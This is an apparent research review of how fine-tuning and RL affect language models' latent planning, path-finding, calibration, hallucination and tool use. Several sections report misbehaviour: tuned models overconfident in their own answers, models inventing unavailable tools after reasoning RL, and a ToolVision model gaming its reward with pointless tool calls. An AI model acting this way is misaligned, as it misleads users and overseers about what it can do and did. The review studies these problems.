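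Nainani and colleagues applied the tests to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using the first 60 tasks that its instruct version solved in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. They could classify 24 of them. The instruct model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. (On the carrot couplet, the instruct model improvised. It ended its line with "habit", but no feature for that word had any effect until the last moment.)

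The task selection guarantees the instruct model a perfect score and excludes any task that only the base model could solve. Comparing the base model's results on planned tasks with its results on the others is more informative. It failed six of the 24 tasks, and all six were planned ones. If the failures had fallen at random, the chance of this would be about 1.3%, but the planned tasks may just be harder.

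One case involves the $n$-th tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers and equals $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. As the instruct model opens the first bracket of this formula, features for the "2" in $n+2$ are already active, and suppressing them makes it write a faulty recursive function instead. The base model has features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it writes the wrong formula $1+2(n-1)$. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. Since this involved no training, the base model must already have been able to produce the formula, and a competing plan must have prevented it from doing so.

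Another task asks for the largest number that a list of digits can form. The instruct model planned to sort the digits. The base model worked toward producing the token "max" and never sorted them, and it had no suppressed alternative to recover. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. That fits the tetrahedral case well, but in the digits case, tuning may have supplied a plan that the base model lacked, even if the base model could plan on other tasks.

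The tests also place some plans suspiciously early. They trace the plan for "2" to "find", which comes before "tetrahedral number" in the prompt. A language model reads from left to right, so its activity at "find" can't depend on which number the task asks for. Suppressing a feature there may just disturb later processing. The repaired formula is harder to explain this way, because a random disturbance is unlikely to turn a wrong formula into the right one. The evidence is also limited because the autoencoders came from the base model only, and because Gemma's instruct version has had RL as well as SFT.

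### Latent planning and model size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides latent planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it. For example, given the paper's prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an", although "a" is far more common in English.

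Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used the released, post-trained versions of five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and did so less often when they removed the features for the upcoming noun. Amplifying those features fivefold made the middle-sized models much more likely to choose "an", so these models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

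In a second task, models had to write how many animals remained after some had left. Smaller models correctly calculated that the answer was one but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of longer plans, in which a model works backward from a rhyme to choose the words of the whole line. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme, and they could switch it to a different rhyme about 40% of the time by changing features at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

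An appendix compares the post-trained models with their base versions. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an". The post-trained models were much better at choosing "is", and only they eventually became reliable at it. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, because choosing "an" resembles ordinary text, while choosing "is" involves arithmetic, which post-training emphasises. The base models could do the arithmetic too, and gave the right number even after the wrong verb. As in the tetrahedral case, post-training apparently helped the model use an ability it already had when it was needed.

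Size doesn't guarantee even this much. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information that a model encodes from information that it uses. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers to predict a couplet's rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. In the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the evidence of rhyme information in that state grew stronger with size. They then replaced the state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, to test whether the model would follow the new rhyme.

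This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples from Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. The other two models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even though the rhyme information was also available at the line break. According to Ma and Rui, an earlier study, *What's the plan?* (2026), also found that most open models of up to about 30 billion parameters rely on that last word.

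Probes alone can be misleading evidence of planning. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that a model's internal state predicts its upcoming tokens poorly beyond a short distance, but predicts them better as the model's own output builds up in the context. This could mean that the model's plan becomes firmer, but it is only a correlation. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict the output of a model that is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning.

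Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why pretraining produces so little latent planning. During pretraining, the model always continues from the real text. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having looked ahead. The same is true of SFT. In RL, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so RL may encourage planning more strongly. Hanna and Ameisen don't test this idea, but theoretical work on written plans examines a simpler version of it.

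### Planning as finding a path

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats planning as finding a path through a graph, where the nodes are situations and the arrows are permitted moves. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, each arrangement of the blocks is a node, and an arrow joins two arrangements if moving one block turns the first into the second. The researchers train a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on lines of text that each give a start, a target and a valid path between them. They then test whether the model can write paths for new pairs of start and target.

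A perfect planner needs two kinds of information. It must know which nodes it can move to from the current one, and which of those can lead to the target. The researchers prove that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, the score for each possible next node $k$ is the sum of one number for each:

$$\text{score}(k) = W^M_{\text{current},\,k} + W^V_{\text{target},\,k}$$

Training raises $W^M$ for moves that appear in the example paths, and $W^V$ for nodes that appear as steps on the way to the target. It can't raise either for connections that can be inferred from the examples but never appear in them.

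Take four nodes, with arrows from A to B, from A to C and from B to D. The only route from A to D is through B, and C is a dead end. Suppose the training text contains each arrow once as a path of its own, so that the model reads a path from A to B, one from A to C and one from B to D. Now ask it to go from A to D:

| Possible next node | Move from A appears in training | Appears as a step towards D | Correct |
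|---|---|---|---|
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |
| D | no | yes | no |

The middle column has "no" for B because B appears only as the start of the path to D, so the model never had to predict it as a next step towards D. $W^V$ for B therefore stays low. As a result, the model scores B and C equally, and may well choose the dead end or jump straight to D. A person who had read the same three paths would join two of them to get from A to D. The model would have no difficulty if the training text also contained the whole path A, B, D.

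More training on the same text doesn't help, because the loss is lowest when the model's predictions match how often each step occurs in the data. In experiments on graphs with 100 to 500 nodes, accuracy was usually much lower for pairs of nodes that required joining several training paths, even in a six-layer transformer. A follow-up, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), uses the same kind of graph to study models that learn to predict several tokens at once.

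The theory applies to models that must produce a path directly from their weights. A model that can reason in writing could first note that B leads to D and then look for a way to B. An agent may also be able to use its tools to find out which moves are open. The theory therefore shows a limit on plans written without intermediate reasoning, and it gives good reason to expect planning errors when training examples contain only finished plans.

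### What exploration adds

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team compares this kind of training, which they now call SFT, with RL. Let $N_{i,j,k}$ be the number of times that the examples move from node $j$ to node $k$ when the target is $i$. If the model's choice depends only on the target and the current node, as it nearly does in their experiments, the best possible result of SFT is

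$$p(k \mid i, j) = \frac{N_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{i,j,k'}}$$

The model copies the frequencies in its examples. If nine demonstrations out of ten take one route and the tenth takes another, it will take the first route 90% of the time, even if both are equally good. In the four-node graph, no example shows a move from A with D as the target, so the model has no frequencies to copy. Its choice there doesn't affect the loss, so SFT doesn't train it to prefer B.

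RL could solve this without a demonstration. Suppose the model chooses among B, C and D at random when asked to go from A to D. About a third of its attempts go to B. It has already learned the move from B to D, so those attempts succeed, and a checker that tests whether each move is permitted rewards them. RL then makes the model more likely to choose B, until it nearly always does. As in the experiments on solution support, this depends on some attempts succeeding.

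Wang and colleagues prove that with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, each RL update is the same as SFT on the correct paths the model has just produced. In this setting, RL's advantage comes entirely from new data. That seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' experiment on string functions, where training on the model's own correct solutions did far worse than RL. One difference is that GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely, whereas in the theorem's setting they have no effect on the update.

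The main experiment used a one-layer transformer and a graph of 100 nodes. RL and SFT used the same pairs of start and target nodes, and the test used new pairs. Accuracy on the new pairs fell steadily with continued SFT on the same paths, but rose with RL. Training on one pair can help with another because a newly discovered route to node D may pass through node A, which teaches the model what to do at A when D is the target.

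In this setting, RL narrows the range of plans the model can produce. After the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, the number of different correct paths it produced continued to fall until only one remained for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs then started to drop. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved variety but limited accuracy. Q-learning, another form of RL, kept the variety and did better on new pairs when it rewarded individual steps, but it failed almost completely when it rewarded only the final outcome. An agent that had memorised a single route would presumably struggle if a tool on that route stopped working.

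These transformers had no general pretraining, and they learned the graph only from example paths. The theory therefore compares imitation with exploration and can't show what pretraining contributes. The limit it finds on imitation should apply to next-token prediction at any stage of training, but a large pretraining corpus may contain so many overlapping paths that the model has few connections left to work out.

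### What tuned planners learn about their moves

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) used SFT to teach the 9-billion-parameter instruct version of Gemma 2 to write complete plans for Blocksworld and for a puzzle about delivering packages by air. They wanted to know whether a model that plans well after SFT has also learned how the puzzle works.

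The training data contained equal numbers of three kinds of plan. Optimal plans came from a conventional planning program. Random-walk plans consisted of a few random legal moves, with the final arrangement used as the goal. The third set also consisted of random moves, but never returned to an earlier arrangement. On new puzzles of the same size as those in training, the models tuned on all three sets succeeded almost every time.

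Probes of the models' internal states distinguished legal from illegal moves almost perfectly. They could also detect whether the robot arm was empty, but could not reliably identify which block was on which. Emami and colleagues call this a partial recovery of the puzzle's rules.

They also checked whether a model assigned higher probability to every legal next move than to any illegal one. The table gives the results, in percentages, for Blocksworld, where training used 3 to 5 blocks.

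| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | All legal moves ranked above illegal ones | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks without repeats | 99 | 36 | 53 | 6 |
| Optimal plans | 100 | 9 | 59 | 14 |

The model tuned on optimal plans gave high probability to its planned move and almost none to other legal moves. The counting formula predicts this, since an optimal plan shows only one move in each situation. The model still had information about the other moves internally, but that information didn't affect its output.

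The random-walk model was the best at ranking legal moves, but it reached no goals in puzzles with six or more blocks. With six blocks, 72% of its plans still contained only legal moves. Its training walks were at most five moves long, and larger puzzles generally need longer plans. Making legal moves and finding a route to the goal are separate skills here, and the training examples determined how much of each the model learned.

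These comparisons are all between tuned models, so they don't show how much Gemma's internal states already distinguished before SFT. However, Emami and colleagues mention that both a small transformer trained from scratch on the same plans and a tuned Llama 3 struggled to reach reasonable performance. Some of Gemma's success must therefore have come from its earlier training, although the small transformer also had far fewer parameters.

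### SFT and RL on planning benchmarks

Twenty thousand plans taught Gemma to solve small Blocksworld puzzles. With only a hundred examples, SFT can make a planner worse. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, compared SFT with RL on written plans for Blocksworld, for trips in the TravelPlanner benchmark, and for tool use in T-Eval. A plan for a trip passes only if it satisfies every condition, such as the budget and the traveller's preferred food. They also tested their own version of RL, called CARL, which adds a second reward:

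$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\right]$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the plan $y$ is valid and 0 otherwise. The other term compares the probability the model gives that plan with the constraints in the prompt ($x$) and without them ($x_{\setminus C}$). The reward is larger when the constraints have more influence on the plan.

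| Model and training | Blocksworld | TravelPlanner | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 31.2 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| SFT | 14.2 | 8.3 | 83.5 |
| Standard RL | 73.8 | 45.0 | 87.3 |
| CARL | 77.2 | 56.1 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no further training | 1.4 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| SFT | 12.6 | 3.9 | 86.0 |
| Standard RL | 42.0 | 5.6 | 86.4 |
| CARL | 52.6 | 11.7 | 87.5 |

RL has a large lead on Blocksworld, but the comparison is quite unfair to SFT. Each SFT example contained a single finished plan and no reasoning, while the models in RL could write thousands of tokens before they answered. SFT also had only 100 demonstrations, one for each training problem, while RL made nearly 77,000 attempts at the same problems (150 steps with 512 attempts in each). The table is good evidence against training on a few plans without reasoning, but it can't show how well RL would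 compare with SFT trained on a large set of varied plans that include their reasoning.

CARL's extra reward measures whether the model responds to a constraint, not whether it obeys it. A plan could respond to a budget by exceeding it and still earn this reward. Only the task reward checks the result, and Qi and colleagues keep the extra reward's weight $\alpha$ at 0.001. Raising it to 0.01 brought the Blocksworld score well below that of standard RL. Still, a small amount of this reward helps where success is rare. Standard RL failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 because none of the model's attempts produced a valid plan, whereas CARL still provided a training signal.

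Two older models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, share a base model, so their scores show the effect of different post-training. R1's post-training used RL to teach it to reason at length before answering. Qi and colleagues report that V3 scored 44.8% on Blocksworld and R1 scored 98.2%. On TravelPlanner, V3 scored 2.2% and R1 scored 12.2%, so even a model that solves nearly all Blocksworld problems can fail most of the time when it must keep track of many ordinary constraints.

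### From written plans to action

Qi and colleagues also tested their Blocksworld-trained models, without further training, on tasks that require multi-step action. In ALFWorld, the household simulator, Qwen3-8B completed 21.9% of tasks before the Blocksworld training, 18.8% after standard RL and 21.1% after CARL. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, the success rates were 0.8%, 0.8% and 1.6%, in the same order. Transfer was poor even between written planning tasks. Training on TravelPlanner raised the share of fully valid plans on TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark, from zero to 0.2% with standard RL and 1.1% with CARL.

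The unfamiliar interface may have caused part of the problem in ALFWorld and WebShop. But both also require an agent to respond to what it finds, whereas a puzzle with known rules can be planned completely in advance. Practice at acting has helped much more. AgentTuning, for example, produced a large gain on household chores, although the model had trained on similar chores. Over many steps, an agent's earlier errors can also ruin a plan that was sound when the agent made it.

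## Does tuning weaken a model's sense of its own limits?

An agent whose plan is failing can still avoid harm if it checks a result, asks the user or stops in time. To do that, it needs some signal of how likely it is to be wrong. If an agent is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, a developer can let it act alone above that level and have it ask below it. If its confidence is 95% whether it is right or wrong, no threshold can separate its correct actions from its mistakes.

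### How to measure calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%, so that bin has a gap of 15 points. It gives the other 40 with 65% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%, so that bin has a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, which is 11 points.

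A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero, but its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also describes the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This model would have a Brier score of 0.21, while a model that was always certain and always right would have a score of 0.

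They also distinguish three kinds of confidence: the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one and badly in another.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why next-token prediction tends to make base models calibrated, even though nobody trains them for that. To measure a model's confidence, they sample 50 answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same thing and take the share of the largest group. If 35 of the 50 name Paris, in whatever words, the model's confidence is 70%.

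Now take a set of questions on which a base model has 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. If all the other answers count as one, its average loss on the choice of answer is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered the probability of its favourite answers to 60%, the loss would be

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.673$$

Training could therefore still reduce a poorly calibrated model's loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

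The rest of the argument is conjecture, based on the assumption that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy for the network to learn. The adjustment has to begin with the first token, so it is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation, where the model has to work through the steps before it can tell what its answer will be.

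More than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters support this account. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. When the same models reasoned in writing about mathematics, they lost this calibration and became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up a fairly small share of the samples. This is a serious limit for agents, which usually reason before they act.

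### After post-training

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their released, post-trained versions on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They used the probability a model gave each letter, A to D, as its confidence in that option. They also ran each tuned model with and without its chat template, which separates the effect of training from that of the format. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

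| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. The chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. The increase in ECE from post-training ranged from about 2 points in the larger Llama model to 32 in the smaller Gemma model, and in each family it was smaller for the larger model.

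The base models were well calibrated only in their probabilities. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the ECE was 17 to 52 points for the base models and 41 to 71 for the tuned models with their chat template. So post-training worsened the calibration of stated confidence, which was already poor.

### Confidence in one's own answers

In a further experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same candidate answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Models' confidence was higher when the answer appeared as their own, by 18 points when they gave a percentage and by 27 points when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias.

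Only one of the four options in each question can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

The researchers suggest that the model treats an answer's presence in the assistant's turn as evidence that it had reason to choose that answer, since a model normally writes the answer it finds most likely. This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

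One recommendation is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This reduces expected calibration error (ECE), but three-quarters of the candidate answers in the MMLU test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have helped. The bias also appeared on questions without listed options, so the test format can't explain all of it. Still, confidence in right and wrong answers mostly overlapped, and lowering both does little to separate them.

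An agent that reviews its own work is at a disadvantage because its earlier steps all appear in its own turns. Giving the draft to a fresh copy of the model, as if someone else had written it, may work better, though these experiments covered only questions with a definite answer.

### Is SFT to blame?

The released models had gone through preference training or RL as well as SFT. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, this difference should affect calibration. SFT minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, so poor calibration still increases the loss. RL maximises average reward instead. If one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that chooses them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, while a model that always chooses the first gets 0.7. RL therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, which amounts to 100% confidence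 in an answer that is right 70% of the time.

In a test of three versions of Mistral-7B (the base model, one with SFT only, and one with SFT followed by DPO), the DPO version was by far the worst calibrated. The SFT version's calibration was closer to the base model's.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found more harm from SFT. On TriviaQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 16.3 points after SFT, 19.6 after DPO and 21.2 after RL, so about three-quarters of the final error was already there after SFT.

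The two results may conflict partly because the studies measure confidence differently. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. In "The capital of France is Paris", only the last word answers the question. SFT makes the other words more predictable, which raises the average even if the model is no surer that the capital is Paris. Sampling responses and grouping them by meaning avoids this problem. The studies also used different SFT data, so we can conclude that SFT can harm calibration, but not that it always causes most of the harm.

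### What remains inside a tuned model

Tuned models may still have much of the information about their limits that their confidence no longer reflects. Tan and colleagues gave tuned models' answers to their base models and used the base models' probabilities as the confidence scores. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.3 to 3.1 points.

They then got nearly the same result without running the base model each time. They trained a single linear layer, on questions without their correct answers, to translate the tuned model's final internal state into the base model's. Passing the result through the base model's output layer gave an ECE of 3.9 points. Because such a simple translation works, the tuned model must still contain most of what it needs to reproduce the base model's confidence. Recovery was only partial on harder sets of questions.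 On SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles, the translation lowered ECE from 52.6 points to 31.3, but even the base model's own probabilities gave 29.6.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the internal state of the base model Qwen2.5-7B. One direction in that state correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts. Another predicted the confidence it would state. The two were almost perpendicular, so the model made little use of the information about its accuracy when stating its confidence. When it had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the two directions pointed in opposing ways. This gap existed before any instruction tuning, which fits how poorly base models' stated confidence matches their accuracy on MMLU.

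The researchers could also raise or lower a tuned model's stated confidence with a vector taken from its base model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vector moved average stated confidence from 88% to anywhere between 39% and 99%. They take this as a sign that tuned models still have an accuracy signal but fail to express it. But the vector controls how confident a model sounds, so the fact that it still works after tuning doesn't show that the accuracy signal survived. The results from *BaseCal* are better evidence that it did.

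### Facts the model didn't know

An older worry about SFT is that training a model to state facts it doesn't know will teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on a PaLM 2 base model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

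The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it did learn them, it got more of the other questions wrong. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples. If the training set is half known and half unknown, a model would score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and about 36.4% after learning both halves. Stopping early therefore prevents most of the harm, and so does removing the unknown facts. With the natural mixture of facts, accuracy fell only from 43.5% to 41.8% between the best stopping point and 50 passes over the data.

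*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 facts it hadn't known. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

They then tested whether the model was picking up a habit of answering regardless of what it knows. If so, the form of the new facts shouldn't matter. They taught the model invented facts about either places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random identifiers. Forgetting increased with the number of realistic names, but even a million facts about identifiers caused almost none. The main cause therefore seems to be interference between similar names, where learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, can disturb what the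 model knows about Milan.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy to about 2 points by penalizing the model when its output moved away from that of an earlier copy. In a more realistic test on 15,000 general instructions, ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by only 2.6 points, so this harm is probably modest in normal instruction tuning.

These experiments show that tuning damaged models' factual knowledge, but they don't show whether it damaged their ability to recognize what they don't know. They score questions that the model could answer before tuning, and don't test whether it answers "I don't know" to the others. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions are much like the responses to unfamiliar facts in their training examples. A model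 trained on confident responses to such facts will therefore probably answer unfamiliar questions confidently, and including "I don't know" responses in the examples might teach it to give that answer instead.

### From exam questions to tool calls

Calibration on multiple-choice questions is only weak evidence about agents. A multiple-choice question has a fixed list of options and can be answered with one token, whereas an agent has to judge whether a tool is suitable, whether it has the right arguments and whether the task is finished, often after a long stretch of reasoning. The user or the next program in the chain usually sees the agent's text and actions but not its probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration scores in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so there is little published evidence about the models that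 companies use as agents.

Testing what an agent does at the limit of its abilities is more informative. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) uses questions that no model can answer without a tool, such as requests for live information or database records. The model can answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that it can't answer. Any direct answer is made up. Some prompts include no tools, so any call must be to an invented one. Llama 3.1 8B made such calls 67% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 21% and GPT-4o 26%.

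They also trained models from a true base model, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B, which makes the effect of SFT easier to see. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns come from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark.

| Training | Right choice of behaviour | Invented tool calls | Correct calls | Unsuitable tools left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary tool data | 49.1 | 19 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
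| SFT with When2Call examples added | 68.2 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| SFT on ordinary tool data, then preference training on When2Call | 70.0 | 1.2 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

Public tool-use datasets contain many examples of calling the available tools and few of declining to. Adding examples of declining to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model much better at it, but also made it too cautious, so it made fewer correct calls. Preference training avoided this problem, perhaps because each example pairs the right behaviour with a wrong one. However, the preference dataset was also larger and included pairs of correct and faulty calls, which may explain part of the difference.

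This result complicates the case against preference training. The training can make a model's behaviour more reliable even if it makes the model's probabilities less reliable, as long as the preferences reward the model for asking or declining when it should.

### Reasoning and invented tools

RL can have the opposite effect. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that needed a particular tool, but supplied either no tools or only an irrelevant one. They counted it as a failure if the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool tasks with RL, once with written reasoning before each call and once without.

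| Training | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Failures also rose when the researchers used RL to train the model on school mathematics, which involves no tools. They conclude that reasoning itself, more than RL, drives the increase. But the model that reasoned also learned far more from its training, as its reward shows, so it may have failed more simply because training changed it more. When the prompt contained no tools, the requests also named the tool to use, which encourages a model to act as if that tool were available. Newer models did much better on these requests. Qwen3-8B failed on 4.1% with its reasoning mode off and 5.4% with it on.

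Telling the model not to use tools missing from the prompt barely helped, lowering its failure rate when no tools were available from 90.2% to 87.5%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but one DPO experiment is too little evidence for that conclusion. In When2Call, preference training made the 8-billion-parameter model much less likely to invent tools without changing its rate of correct calls.

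### Teaching a model when a tool helps

When2Call leaves out questions that a model could answer with or without a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes them, with tasks at three levels of difficulty. Models can usually solve the easy tasks without tools, so calling one is usually unnecessary, but they almost never solve the hard tasks without them. For the tasks in between, making the right decision depends on how well the model can judge its own chances.

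Training a model to decide whether to use a tool has to take account of the particular model. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions about images and can crop them, read text in them or locate objects. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped using tools, because every call was another chance to fail. When they gave a bonus for every correct answer that used a tool, the model made pointless calls, such as displaying the same image again.

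Their solution was to measure where tools help. Before RL, the model tried each question 16 times without tools. If it succeeded at most eight times, it tried eight more times with tools available. The reward for an attempt was then

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{proto}} + w\,R_{\text{mut}} - 0.05\max(0,\, n-6)$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a correct answer and $R_{\text{proto}}$ rewards a valid format. $R_{\text{mut}}$ is 1 if the model used a tool without errors and got the answer right, and $n$ is the number of tool calls. The weight $w$ was 0.5 on questions where tools had clearly helped, 0.2 where they had helped once, and 0 where the model could usually answer alone. The model trained with these weights scored 85.9 on V*, a test of finding small details in large images, compared with 77.0 for the version with the same bonus on every question.

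Imitating a stronger model's tool use during SFT lowered the V* score from 77.5 to 59.7. The stronger model could crop an image by estimating coordinates, and the smaller one learned to do the same but couldn't tell where to crop. Mao and colleagues therefore kept only demonstrations whose steps produced evidence that helped a group of models, including small ones, to answer. SFT on these scored 77.0, no better than the original model, but it led to a better result after RL than imitating the stronger model did.

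The method teaches a model when a tool is worth using but not when to give up. Mao and colleagues removed the questions that the model couldn't solve even with tools, so it got no practice recognising them.

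## Why do errors build up over long tasks?

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail most of its long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and no failure can be repaired, the chance of completing all $T$ steps is $p^T$. With 99% success per step, the agent would complete about 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task an agent can complete with probability $s$:

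$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. One that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, although the two agents' scores would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps.

Neither assumption holds for real agents. Their failures aren't independent, because misreading the request at the start can spoil every later step. They can also repair many failures, as when a coding agent reads an error message and edits the file again. Suppose the first agent repairs four out of five of its failed steps. Its effective success rate per step is then 99.8%, the same as if it had made a fifth as many errors, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%.

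### What expert trajectories leave out

In trajectory tuning, a student model learns what to do in situations that the expert reached, but when it works alone, its own actions determine which situations it reaches. This mismatch is called covariate shift. If the expert in the calendar task always invites the right Priya, no demonstration shows how to cancel an invitation to the wrong one. A student that makes this mistake has to guess what to do next, and a bad guess takes it further from its training data.

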